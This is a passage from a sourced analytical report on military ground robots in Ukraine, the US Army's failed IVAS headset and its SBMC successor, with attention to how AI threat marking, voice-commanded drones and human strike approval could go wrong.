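The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs, the Kyiv Independent reports. El Greco says his side usually assigns robots to supply and evacuation first, then to engineering work such as clearing mines, and to direct attack last. Robots also lay mines, scout and launch drones. In the Third Army Corps, robots and their operators do about 60% of mine clearance, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (2026).

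Estimates of the share of medical evacuations carried out by robots differ widely. A commander in the Third Army Corps said that robots handled up to 90% of evacuations and 80% of supply tasks in its offensive, according to 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts the robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. Neither source defines what it counted, but both figures could be roughly right if the corps counted trips out of forward positions and the lower figure covers every medical transfer in the country.

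Evacuation by robot is slow and frightening. In *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*, Vivdych (2026) describes a wounded soldier near Dobropillia in autumn 2026 who needed more than a liter of blood, delivered by drone, before a robot could take him 14 kilometers to safer ground. A mission that brought out two wounded soldiers near Pokrovsk lasted about seven hours, according to Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots*. UNIAN reports that some wounded soldiers refuse to be evacuated this way. They may be right to hesitate, since the robot moves slowly over mostly open ground.

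Robots can also endanger people. Dagens describes one that carried supplies to a wounded Ukrainian hiding with two Russian prisoners near Kostiantynivka. Russian forces noticed the movement and attacked with artillery and drones, and one of the prisoners died. Soldiers from another brigade risked attack to recover broken robots near Pokrovsk. Even so, carrying the same loads by hand or truck would expose far more people. Defense News reports that Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, though their effect would be hard to separate from other changes in the same period.

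### Keeping the link

Ukrainian units connect to many of their robots through Starlink. A satellite link solves the line-of-sight problem because the robot's antenna only needs a clear view of the sky, but dense forest can block it and the unit depends on a foreign company's network. Other robots, especially those carrying explosives, trail a fiber-optic cable. Roy Gardiner, an analyst quoted in the Forbes report, considers cable and ground robots an ideal match. Hills and trees don't block a cable's signal. A supply robot could catch the cable in its wheels when it drives back over it, but a robot that blows itself up doesn't make a return trip.

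El Greco says that jamming accounts for very few lost robots. This suggests that satellite and cable links work fairly well, and it weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to let ground robots choose their own targets. However, if a robot loses its signal and stops in the open, an FPV drone may then destroy it, and soldiers would probably record the drone as the cause.

### Fewer than a hundred people and about 30 drones

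In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with a first wave of ground robots and drones and no infantry. On December 20, a brigade spokesperson announced the attack without giving its date, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024). Some of the ground robots carried explosives and others carried machine guns. FPV, bomber and reconnaissance drones flew above them.

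The brigade's commander gave the units a week to organize the attack. They rehearsed it three times and moved the drones to their starting points 48 hours before it began. The attack took an hour or two, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), which draws on interviews with officers. It used about 30 drones and involved fewer than 100 people, including pilots, planners and support staff. Each drone had its own pilot, and the pilots watched a shared video feed from different places.

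The robots therefore moved people away from the fighting without obviously reducing the number needed. They did not hold the ground they attacked, and infantry moved in right afterward to secure it. Russian troops fired at the robots without success. One robot got stuck in the mud and a turret vehicle bogged down on the way back, so terrain caused more trouble than the enemy did. The Russians had not expected robots on the ground, and that surprise would be hard to repeat.

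### Larger attacks in 2026

Ukrainians have announced a first robot-only assault at least four times, with slightly different conditions each time. An attack in Kharkiv region in July 2025 followed the one at Lyptsi. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots alone had captured a position, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Reports of the biggest assault so far followed in November, when the Third Army Corps sent 28 ground robots at Russian positions near Lyman. According to 24 Kanal, 18 carried pairs of anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives.

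Russian sources say that FPV drones and air-dropped bombs stopped the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won, but expects this to matter little because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands. No Ukrainian infantry took part, so none died, which is better than a failed infantry assault but isn't evidence that massed robots can take a defended position. The result fits El Greco's account of what destroys robots, and sending more robots will not help much if the defenders have enough drones.

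In its offensive, Operation Vivaldi, the corps also used heavy bomber drones to drop explosive robots more than 10 kilometers behind Russian lines. As with the U-Hawk and the WOLF, an aircraft carried a ground robot past terrain the robot could not cross. RBC-Ukraine's *Третій корпус першим у світі десантував НРК-камікадзе* reports that Viktor Pavlov, an officer in a ground robot battalion, regards the method as a niche solution, useful mainly for getting past rivers, swamps and thick forest. The carrier drone can lift only a limited weight, and setting a robot down gently is difficult.

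### Who pulls the trigger

As far as public evidence shows, people decide when Ukraine's armed ground robots fire or explode. According to The Decoder's summary of a CSIS study, operators steered the Lyptsi robots by hand, and no system in Ukraine handled the whole kill chain by itself. Ukraine's AI tools did separate jobs, such as navigation and target recognition. The Lava regiment's drive extends the navigation work and does not involve weapons. 24 Kanal writes that the robots dropped behind Russian lines advance autonomously to preset targets. If so, people still chose those targets.

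The same vehicle can easily switch from hauling supplies to fighting. According to HDT's data sheets, several makers have mounted remote weapon stations on the WOLF, with guns of up to 30 mm, and test-fired them. In Ukraine, troops can turn a supply robot into a bomb by loading it with explosives. In an attack in Kostiantynivka reported in May 2026, the 100th Mechanized Brigade used one robot as a decoy while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives into the back of a building that eight Russian soldiers had entered. A third robot brought equipment to the Ukrainian troops outside.

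### Surrendering to a robot

Soldiers in a building like that have little chance to surrender, because they may not see the robot until it explodes. Some got the chance in the July 2025 attack in the Kharkiv region. The 3rd Assault Brigade hit a fortified position with FPV drones and with ground robots carrying anti-tank mines. As another robot approached a ruined dugout, the surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025). The Ukrainians saw it through a drone's camera and held off attacking. Drones then guided two soldiers to Ukrainian lines. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025) notes that the brigade released the account itself and did not give the exact date.

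People therefore recognized and accepted the surrender. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered the position only after the Russians had given up. The Ukrainians used the machines to threaten, watch and escort the Russians.

The first step, recognizing a surrender, would be hard for software. It might be trained to detect white flags and raised hands, but the Russians used a handwritten message on cardboard, and a badly wounded soldier may be unable to signal at all. Someone with raised arms may also be about to throw a grenade. One soldier may surrender while another in the same trench keeps shooting. The law of war forbids attacking the one who has clearly surrendered, but a detector that labels each of them only "person" or "enemy" cannot distinguish between them.

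Accepting a surrender is also difficult because every machine in the attack has to stop, including any that other pilots control, and the surrendering soldier has to understand that they have stopped. A robot can carry a message. When Ukrainian soldiers sent one to rescue a 77-year-old woman near Lyman in April 2026, they painted "Grandma, get on!" on a blanket across it, Defense News reports. A robot could also carry a loudspeaker or a printed sign with instructions for a soldier to drop his weapon and follow the drone.

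Remote control gives soldiers more time to judge whether someone is surrendering. An infantryman who may be facing a grenade has perhaps a second to decide, whereas an operator in a basement miles away risks only a machine and can wait and look again. This advantage depends on a clear picture and a working link. If the link fails as somebody raises his hands, the robot will kill him if it has been programmed to finish its attack, but not if it has been programmed to stop.

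A robot also can't search or guard a prisoner, and one built to explode can only detonate or not detonate. Drones led two men across the lines, but they would struggle to lead 20, with some wounded and all at risk of fire from their own side. An attack without infantry still needs soldiers close enough to receive anyone who surrenders.

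## IVAS, the US Army headset that failed its tests

Infantry soldiers on the move can't keep looking down at a tablet, so the US Army tried to put the screen in front of their eyes. Its Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was an augmented-reality headset that drew maps, symbols and camera images over the wearer's view. Microsoft built nearly 10,000 headsets before the Army decided not to send them to combat units.

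Microsoft won the first award in November 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) values that agreement at up to $22 billion over ten years, but MeriTalk's *DoD OIG Scorches AR Headset Purchase Process, Warns $22B Could Be Wasted* dates the $21.88 billion contract to March 2021. The later date seems more likely because the Army spent the first two years on prototypes.

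The $21.88 billion was a ceiling that allowed for sales to other US services and foreign armies. The Army itself planned to buy 121,500 headsets, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). Actual spending was much lower, at an estimated $1.8 billion, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress. That is about $180,000 per headset, including development.

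### Maps, cameras and a gunsight in one display

The first prototype, in 2019, was Microsoft's commercial HoloLens 2 with a thermal sensor added. Later versions had a tougher body and combined low-light cameras, which amplify moonlight and starlight, with a thermal sensor, which detects heat and works in complete darkness. A body-worn computer called a puck ran the display, and each soldier carried three batteries shaped to fit against the body.

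The wearer could see a compass, a map and teammates' positions, and a radio shared data across an infantry company. A short-range wireless link also sent the headset the image from a thermal sight on the rifle. In principle, a soldier could aim around a corner by holding out the rifle and watching the display.

IVAS mostly helped soldiers with sensing and with command and control. It showed them where things were and left them to decide what was a target. Some prototypes could also translate text and identify persons of interest, and special operations troops liked both features.

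### What the display costs its wearer

Latency is the delay between something happening and its appearance on the display. When the wearer's head turns, a delayed image ends up in the wrong place:

angular error = turning speed × delay

If a soldier turns their head at 100 degrees a second and the thermal image is 50 milliseconds late (illustrative figures, not measurements of IVAS), a warm body appears five degrees from its true position. For a person 20 meters away, that is an error of about 1.75 meters. The delay can also misplace the ground for someone running over rocks in the dark. Conventional night-vision goggles amplify light inside a tube with almost no delay, so a headset that relies on digital cameras starts at a disadvantage.

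Latency can also make people ill, because their eyes and inner ears sense different movements. Eyestrain occurs because a headset usually shows its symbols at one fixed optical distance, so the eyes have to keep refocusing between a symbol and the more distant object it marks. The Congressional Research Service notes that some users of commercial headsets have symptoms much like those soldiers reported with IVAS.

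Field of view is the angle that the display covers. At a given distance, the width of the scene inside it is

width = 2 × distance × tan(field of view / 2)

Roque reports in *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds* that after tests in 2021, the Army planned to reduce the display's field of view from 80 to 70 degrees. Version 1.2 reduced it again, to 60. At a distance of 10 meters, these cuts shrink the width the display covers from 16.8 meters to 14 and then to 11.5. Conventional goggles cover only about 40 degrees, but soldiers still complained of limited peripheral vision with IVAS, perhaps because the headset blocked more of what they would normally see around the edges.

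Light from the display can also leak out, and an enemy with night-vision equipment may then spot the wearer's face. Soldiers raised this problem in the first field tests. Dimming the display reduces the glow but makes the symbols harder to read.

Weight on the front of a helmet pulls the head forward. The turning force on the neck is the weight times its distance in front of the neck, so one kilogram 20 centimeters forward pulls as hard as two kilograms 10 centimeters forward. A counterweight on the back would balance the pull, but the neck would then support both weights.

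Batteries add to the load a soldier carries. If one set of three lasted eight hours of continuous use, a 72-hour mission would take nine sets, or 27 batteries per soldier, unless the unit could recharge them in the field. A flat battery is also a bigger problem with a combined device than with separate ones, because the soldier loses night vision, the map and the rifle sight's image together.

### Better by day than at night

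The Pentagon's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), covered IVAS in its annual reports. Soldiers and marines tested prototypes at Fort Pickett, Virginia, in October and November 2019. DOT&E reported that they moved faster in daylight because the headset showed them where they were. In one exercise, 49 of them carried out ambushes and attacks against a smaller enemy force. The headset helped them keep formation and detect opponents who would otherwise have stayed hidden.

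IVAS was least useful indoors, at night and close to the enemy. Delay in the thermal image made it hard to move, and the low-light cameras detected fewer people as the moonlight faded. The shock of firing a rifle sometimes made the screen freeze or go blank. Opinions of the prototype depended on what equipment troops already had. Regular infantry and marines generally liked it, but Rangers and Special Forces thought most of its functions were no improvement.

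The Army replied that it had fixed most of these faults or would do so before issuing the headset, according to Janes' *US Army IVAS problems fixed since DOT&E findings*. That was a reasonable answer about a prototype built on a commercial product. But in December 2020, after another round of trials, the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided it verified the fixes before issuing them. In the 2021 tests, Roque reports, soldiers had headaches, nausea and neck strain and could not complete essential combat tasks. The Army postponed its main operational test.

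### The company that did better without it

The most important test took place in May and June 2022 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. An infantry company ran two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its existing equipment, which included night-vision goggles and Nett Warrior, a system that shows maps on a chest-mounted phone. The soldiers also fired live ammunition with each set of equipment on three ranges, by day and by night.

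The company was more successful in its missions with the existing equipment than with IVAS, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. On the range where pairs of soldiers moved and fired together, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headache, nausea, neck strain or tunnel vision.

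DOT&E's public summary does not give the number of soldiers or the share with each symptom. A restricted 79-page report has more detail. According to a summary of it described in Bloomberg News' *Microsoft’s Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022), more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours. If those who felt discomfort are the majority DOT&E reported, over 40% of all testers felt unwell within three hours of wear during the 72-hour missions.

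This is fairly strong evidence against version 1.0, because the results for mission success, shooting and soldiers' preferences all agreed. But only one company took part, and the public summary gives no comparison for the other two ranges. It also omits how many soldiers had symptoms with their existing goggles, which can strain the neck too.

Leaders and soldiers told the testers that IVAS improved navigation and the coordination of the unit's movements, but that it did not help them complete their mission. Both can be true, because a display's physical and perceptual drawbacks can cancel the benefit of the information it shows. A soldier who reaches the right building sooner, but then sees poorly, feels sick and shoots more slowly, may be worse off than one who had to stop and check a phone.

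Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe, even though the system mapped their teammates' positions. The 2019 prototypes had already had problems with position errors, and an error of five meters may put a teammate's marker on the wrong person. The soldier then has to recognize a face, a uniform or a way of moving, which requires a clear picture.

### No passing score

A few weeks before the 2022 test, the Pentagon's inspector general criticized how the Army was judging the headset. The Army had surveyed soldiers after each major trial and used their answers to change the design. But it had never set a minimum level of user acceptance, so it could not tell from the answers whether IVAS had passed or failed. The auditors reviewed the answers to 56 survey questions from the April 2021 trial and found both positive and negative views. The public version of the audit leaves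 out the figures.

The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers might not want to use. Program officials had told them that soldiers would not use IVAS unless they loved it and found that it greatly helped their missions. The auditors wanted the Army to set a minimum level of soldier acceptance before its next trial and to check that the headset met it before production. Congress had already put $350 million of IVAS purchases on hold until the Army finished its operational test.

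The Army called the claim of waste "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army’s futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. It pointed out that the $21.88 billion was only a ceiling. It also argued that first impressions are a poor guide to useful equipment, since soldiers initially disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the motor vehicles that replaced horses. Their answers also depend on tiredness, weather and familiarity with the old equipment.

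The Army's argument is a good reason not to rely on soldiers' opinions alone, since a survey could have led it to reject the first night-vision goggles. But it is a weaker reason not to set a minimum approval score in advance. The Army could have set a low minimum for an unfamiliar device and combined it with scores for shooting and navigation. Without any minimum, officials could treat each bad result as feedback for the next version and keep buying.

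In August 2022, two months after the Fort Bragg test, acquisition chief Doug Bush still cleared the Army to start accepting the first 5,000 headsets, partly for units that focus on training. He said the finding of physical impairment overstated the problem, but that the Army was working on comfort and fit.

### Was it just early hardware?

General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, defended the headset in October 2022 by calling it "a 1.0 system", Defense Daily reported. He expected it to improve over the next couple of years. Microsoft said that working closely with the Army had let it build and modify the device quickly. There were two more versions:

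| Version | Number built | Main changes | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | About 5,000 | First version bought in quantity | May–June 2022 |
| 1.1 | About 5,000 | Better low-light sensor and reliability | None |
| 1.2 | More than 400 prototypes | Redesigned display, better low-light sensor and reliability | Planned for April 2025, then canceled |

A later report gives some support to the defense that the tests used early hardware. In its report for fiscal year 2023, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, said it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective in combat because that version did not represent the one the Army meant to mass-produce. By then, however, the Army had bought 5,000 IVAS 1.0 headsets.

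There is less evidence about version 1.2. In August 2024, the program office had two infantry squads try it at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington, to find out whether its new shape worked better with their weapons, how well the night sensors performed, and whether its network could support robots. DOT&E noted that such trials were not meant to reproduce combat conditions.

In Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, Army spokesperson Ellen Lovett said that version 1.2 improved the low-light sensor and reliability "sufficiently", with minor improvements to the headset's shape, but that it cost too much to produce in large numbers. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes GAO's auditors, who found that version 1.2 did not adequately fix the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet,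 and that users found the product less useful than their older equipment.

An operational assessment of version 1.2 might have settled this disagreement, but the Army canceled it in April 2025 and stopped further production, according to DOT&E. That month the Army also agreed to Microsoft's February request to transfer the contract to Anduril. It moved the work to a successor program, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril says it can draw on 260,000 hours of soldier feedback from IVAS for the new program.

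Both sides may be partly right. Early hardware probably contributed to the worst symptoms and the crashes, and later versions improved on it. But poor night vision was a complaint in 2019 and remained one in GAO's account of version 1.2, so it was not just a first-version fault. Malone (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit*, blames the Army's rapidly changing requirements, which pushed the program toward technologies that were not ready. On that view, a good combat headset may still be possible, but the Army ordered thousands before the technology was ready.

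Soldiers told Task & Purpose in August 2025 that they were wearing some of the IVAS headsets on patrols along the US-Mexico border, and Lovett said the Army has used version 1.2 prototypes there. The patrols could show whether people can tolerate the headset for a whole shift, but they won't show much about how it performs in a firefight.

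## EagleEye and its rivals, helmets that mark threats and command drones

The US Army still wants a display in front of its infantry's eyes. In May 2025 it asked companies for a day-and-night system that would help soldiers on foot understand and direct a fight. The program, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), is the successor to IVAS. The system must also work with ATAK, the map application troops already run on phones. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) quotes Army officials describing SBMC as a "fight first" system that can also help with training.

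Three companies have contracts to build prototypes. One is Rivet, a startup whose chief executive, David Marra, used to lead the IVAS team at Microsoft.

| | Anduril | Rivet | Elbit America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | $159 million, September 2025 | $195 million, September 2025 | $120.5 million, March 2026 |
| Hardware | Glasses with a night-vision bar that folds down over them | Thick glasses, a cable around the helmet and a small carried computer | Head-worn display that combines several sensors; few details published |
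| Prototypes | Low hundreds of the first version; 170 of the second due | 70 delivered of 470 planned | Due in 2026 |

Rivet's contract covers 470 devices and 18 months of engineering and testing, according to Breaking Defense's *'I have got this s— figured out'* (2025). That is about $415,000 per device, though production models should be far cheaper. The Army expected to pay $50,000 to $80,000 for each IVAS headset, and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in DefenseScoop's *Palmer Luckey previews Anduril's new, AI-powered EagleEye headwear ahead of AUSA reveal* that his company expects to charge half as much. At that price, the 121,500 headsets the Army once planned to buy would cost $3.0 billion to $4.9 billion.

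Anduril also holds a separate contract for the software the displays will run on, so it is competing to supply the hardware while building the platform that its rivals' hardware is supposed to use. Elbit America (2026) has hired the consulting firm Booz Allen to build its own "software backbone", and it is unclear how the two systems will work together.

### The glasses and the helmet

Anduril uses the name EagleEye for a family of headsets, which makes its announcements easy to misread. The Army is paying for prototypes of one of these headsets, a pair of glasses that soldiers wear with their existing helmet. Anduril is also developing a complete EagleEye helmet with its own money. According to Defense Daily's *Anduril Unveils EagleEye AI-Powered Headsets, Building Variant For Army's SBMC Program*, Luckey calls the Army glasses the "primary variant" of four and says the others go beyond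 what SBMC currently requires.

The most elaborate variant covers the whole face to protect it from blast. Its display is more than 200 degrees wide but opaque, so the wearer sees only what the cameras and screens provide. Luckey argues that a new helmet is needed because the Army's current one can rotate slightly on the head, which protects the brain in an impact but shifts anything attached to the helmet. A slip of one degree would move a marker by 3.5 meters at 200 meters. Anduril has also shown the helmet to the Australian military, Majumdar reports in *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*. A skeptical commentator in Soldier Systems Daily pointed out that the company had released no weight, ballistic or impact data, which a helmet buyer would ask for first.

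Anduril has made more progress with the glasses. Soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment, a special operations unit, tried the first version at the company's test site near Seattle in early August 2026. It consists of glasses made with Meta and Oakley, a bar of night sensors, a computer, a battery and a controller. The display weighs about 110 grams. Quay Barnett, who runs this business at Anduril, told reporters that the company had already delivered these systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), Anduril later corrected him, saying that it still owned the systems and that the second version would be the formal delivery.

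Barnett also said that the first version was not right for use at night, which is when IVAS performed worst. The second version replaces the folding bar with a digital night-vision display close to the eye. Testing should begin in late January or early February 2027, and the Army could choose a supplier in fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027.

The new display should widen the horizontal field of view by almost 70%, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2, Eyes Potential Army Downselect*. If the baseline is the roughly 40 degrees of conventional goggles, that would be about 68 degrees, slightly more than the last version of IVAS. Road to VR reports that in May 2026 Luckey claimed 84 degrees for EagleEye's night vision, so he may have been describing a different display or measuring differently. Either figure would be a real improvement on goggles,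 but at night the soldier would again see a camera image, with a delay whose length Anduril has not published.

Luckey says that nobody gets sick in EagleEye hardware unless they use it for something like a roller coaster or a spinning helicopter simulator. But infantry ride in real helicopters, where a headset's motion sensors can register the aircraft's turn as a turn of the head, making the symbols drift. Luckey's record at Oculus, the virtual reality company he founded, is a decent reason to expect better optics than IVAS had, but a weaker guide to how the glasses will perform after 72 hours of rain, sweat and broken sleep.

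Nobody outside the program has published test results for any of the three designs. In August 2026 Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers. Marra said in Breaking Defense (2025) that soldiers had already tried Rivet's glasses "in operational conditions" and that the glasses exceeded the Army's requirements. DOT&E plans to cover SBMC in its annual reports, and members of a House committee want GAO to examine how the Army is buying it, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program, Cites Avoiding Past IVAS*.

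L3Harris, a maker of night-vision goggles, said it would connect the Army's existing goggles to Anduril's software in time for the Project Convergence exercise of summer 2026, Janes reports. This cheaper option may be the better purchase if soldiers like the information but dislike the new eyewear.

### From the sensors to a box in the display

A threat marker is the last product of a chain of sensors and software, and each link discards information.

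Threat marking starts with cameras that record faint light and heat. Anduril's own helmet adds sensors that face sideways and backward, and a receiver that picks up radio signals, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Anduril's EagleEye Puts Mission Command and AI Directly into the Warfighter's Helmet*. The receiver can detect a drone's controller behind a wall, where no camera can see it. A signal shows that somebody is transmitting, and perhaps from which direction, but it gives much less information about who it is.

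Fusion software then works out which of these signals come from the same object. Suppose the thermal camera finds two people 300 meters away, a scout with a radio and a farmer, and the receiver detects an enemy radio in that direction. If the bearing is accurate to within 5 degrees, the transmitter could be up to 26 meters to either side of the measured bearing at that distance. Both people may be within that range, so the software could attribute the radio to the farmer.

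Next, recognition software on the soldier's own computer labels the shapes, so it can keep working when the link to other units fails. How much it can recognize depends on how finely the camera divides the scene:

pixels on the object = (pixels across the camera / field of view) × angle the object covers

A camera 1,280 pixels wide (an illustrative figure) that covers 84 degrees has about 15 pixels per degree. A standing person 100 meters away covers roughly one degree and is about 16 pixels tall. A rifle barrel or stock five centimeters thick would cover less than half a pixel, so the software might well detect a person but have almost no basis for deciding whether the person is armed. At 300 meters the person is only five pixels tall. Sending a drone for a closer look helps much more than a sharper display, which cannot restore detail the camera never captured. A wider view makes the problem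 worse unless the camera's resolution also increases.

Anduril's Lattice software then shares the results with other soldiers, vehicles and drones over a mesh network. Anduril says this lets a soldier track threats hidden behind terrain or buildings. In that case, the soldier sees a report of where something was. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 83 meters in a minute, so a minute-old marker could be on the wrong side of a street.

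Sharing can also make weak evidence look strong. If one drone labels a van a rocket launcher, the label may appear on 30 displays, and a soldier who hears three colleagues mention the launcher may think all three saw it themselves. To prevent this, the display would have to show where each report came from, which would take up screen space and the soldier's attention.

Finally, the display places the marker over the wearer's view, where a small error in the headset's direction or a slipping helmet can move it by several meters. Anduril says EagleEye can show which floor of a building a teammate is on. This would be valuable but difficult, because floors are only about three meters apart and satellite positioning works poorly indoors. The company has published no accuracy figures.

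The empty parts of the display are harder to interpret than the markers. Recognition software usually gives each object a score and marks only objects that score above a threshold. If a doorway has no marker, the software may have checked it and found it empty, it may have detected a figure that scored slightly too low, or no sensor may have covered it. All three cases look the same to the soldier unless the display distinguishes them.

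### Speaking, looking and tapping

MIT Technology Review reported in May 2026 that Anduril wants soldiers to give spoken orders, which a large language model would turn into commands. Soldiers could also use eye tracking or taps. Barnett told DefenseScoop that Anduril itself is paying for the voice work because the Army's SBMC requirements do not include it.

Such a system first turns speech into text, then uses a language model to turn the text into something like a completed form, with fields for the machine, the task, the place and any limits. The drone's software acts on the form. A soldier can therefore speak normally instead of memorizing commands, but the form may be wrong even if the system transcribed every word correctly.

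Numbers are especially troublesome in voice commands. Soldiers often give a location as eight digits. If the system recognizes each digit correctly 99% of the time, it gets all eight right only about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and an error of one in the first digit moves the location by 10 kilometers. Gunfire, wind and whispering would raise the error rate. Reading the order back or drawing the place on the map before the drone leaves catches many of these errors but takes a few seconds.

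Eye tracking can show which place a user means by a word like "there". But people look at things for many reasons, and somebody staring at a farmhouse may be worried about it without wanting to send a drone to it, so a gaze interface normally needs a second signal, such as a tap, to confirm the choice. Gaze is also ambiguous over hills, because a line of sight that just clears a ridge may meet the ground a kilometer behind it. Taps and buttons are silent and much less ambiguous, but they need a free hand.

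Voice control of drones already works with other software. Roaten reports in *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units* that operators at a demonstration in Virginia flew two makes of small drone by speaking to Anura, a program from Primordial Labs. The company said the Army had at least 8,000 licenses for experiments, training and testing in 2025.

Some tasks hardly need an interface. A soldier can set himself as "home" for the latest Soldier Borne Sensor, a small scouting drone, and it will follow him. "You're the beacon for the drone," a staff sergeant says in the U.S. Army's *New Army recon drone earns Soldier praise at first fielding*.

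### Finding the artillery

MIT Technology Review describes a task that would use most of the system, in which a soldier sends a drone to find artillery, the software recommends a strike, and the chain of command approves it. Anduril does not appear to have demonstrated the whole sequence in public, so the details that follow are imagined.

A corporal whispers an order to send a drone behind the ridge to look for artillery, but to keep it west of the village. The system converts the order into a form, discarding his exact words and anything that does not fit a field. If the form has no field for places to avoid, the instruction about the village is lost. The system may also mishear "ridge" as "bridge". The display shows a route and a shaded search area on a map, so the corporal can spot either mistake if he checks it before confirming.

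The drone then flies off and searches. Soldiers have done this step using late-model IVAS headsets with Lattice in place of the new equipment. Montanaro (2025) reports in *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025*, a set of captioned Army photographs, that a company from the 10th Mountain Division identified targets and sent out reconnaissance drones during two missions at Camp Beauregard, Louisiana, in August 2025. Montanaro adds that the headset could also show the drone's live video and transfer control of the drone to someone else. Anduril says in Soldier Systems Daily's *Anduril Awarded Contract to Redefine the Future of Mixed Reality* that soldiers tasked drones from more than three kilometers away without a dedicated pilot. The Army captions do not specify whether people or software identified the targets, which matters for the next step.

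In the imagined mission, the corporal sees a moving icon and, a few minutes later, a marker that reads "artillery". The software has discarded nearly all the video, including footage of several farms and a column of people walking along a road. The marker may be correct, or the object may be a truck carrying a long pipe, a wooden decoy, or a gun from the corporal's own army whose crew has switched off its radio. He can check the video, but to do so he needs to know what a howitzer looks like from above, under a net.

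Then the software recommends a strike, perhaps by a rocket battery within range. The corporal sees the weapon, the target and the expected time, but not the lower-ranked options, such as watching the gun for ten minutes to find out where its ammunition comes from. Because the software relies on data in the network, it can allow for friendly troops whose positions it has received, but not for a patrol keeping radio silence, and civilians don't report their positions at all. The recommendation also changes the corporal's task from identifying the object to finding a reason to reject the strike.

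The request goes to a human officer with the authority to approve it, who probably sees coordinates, a label, a still picture and the recommendation. In an ordinary call for artillery fire, an observer describes the target over the radio, and an officer who hears hesitation can ask about it. A form sent by software leaves out the corporal's doubts unless it has a field for them. Both men may also be relying on the same label from the same drone, while the officer assumes that the corporal has seen the gun himself and the corporal assumes that headquarters has better pictures.

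Luckey has said that Army officials tried EagleEye prototypes in training scenarios that included controlling drones and launching loitering munitions. The Army did not respond when DefenseScoop asked about this. If he is right, the final command to a weapon has also had some testing. As far as public evidence shows, the recommendation and its approval, the steps where a mistake would do the most harm, are still only plans.

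### Limited attention

Jonathan Wong of RAND, an American research organization, objected in MIT Technology Review that a soldier's attention is limited. This objection applies to all of these designs. While reading a label, a soldier is not watching the treeline behind it.

Anduril argues that soldiers are already overloaded. Its press release describes a squad leader who has to piece together information from maps, radios and apps to find out where the team is and what headquarters wants. A single display would at least save the time spent switching between them. Barnett says that some functions that used to take 21 button clicks now take two. A short press brings up brief information, a long press brings up more, and another control clears the view.

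Those are sensible changes, and the control that clears the view may be the most important of them. But they make information easier to get without reducing how much of it soldiers have to judge. Suppose each soldier's software in a 30-person platoon raises one alert every ten minutes, which one person can easily handle. If Lattice shares every alert with everyone, each soldier gets three a minute, and at five seconds per alert they take up a quarter of everyone's time. The platoon can avoid this by showing soldiers only the alerts near them, or only those that matter to their role. But somebody has to write the rules for this, and a bad rule can hide an alert that a soldier needs.

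The dispute between Wong and Anduril is mostly about how well software can choose what to leave out. Andy Markoff, a former Marine Raider who runs a competing company, Smack Technologies, thinks this is the hard part and the hardware is easy. He also doubts that a display belongs in front of the eyes. In Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (2026), he recalls eyewear fogging so badly in the jungle at night that going without it seemed less risky. His company is developing a flexible screen for the forearm, modeled on the sleeve that holds a quarterback's list of plays. A forearm screen interrupts less because a soldier has to choose to look at it, but a warning there is also easier to miss. Smack does not yet have a working prototype.

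The 2022 test of IVAS, in which a company did better with its old equipment, supports Wong, although poor optics may explain much of that result. A good test of SBMC would give similar platoons the same mission using the new display, a phone, or existing goggles connected to Lattice. It would count what each platoon missed as well as what it found.

Elbit America's announcement is much more optimistic, describing soldiers who "decide in milliseconds" and act with absolute certainty. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so if a decision to shoot took milliseconds, software would be making it.

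### Agents that give orders to robots

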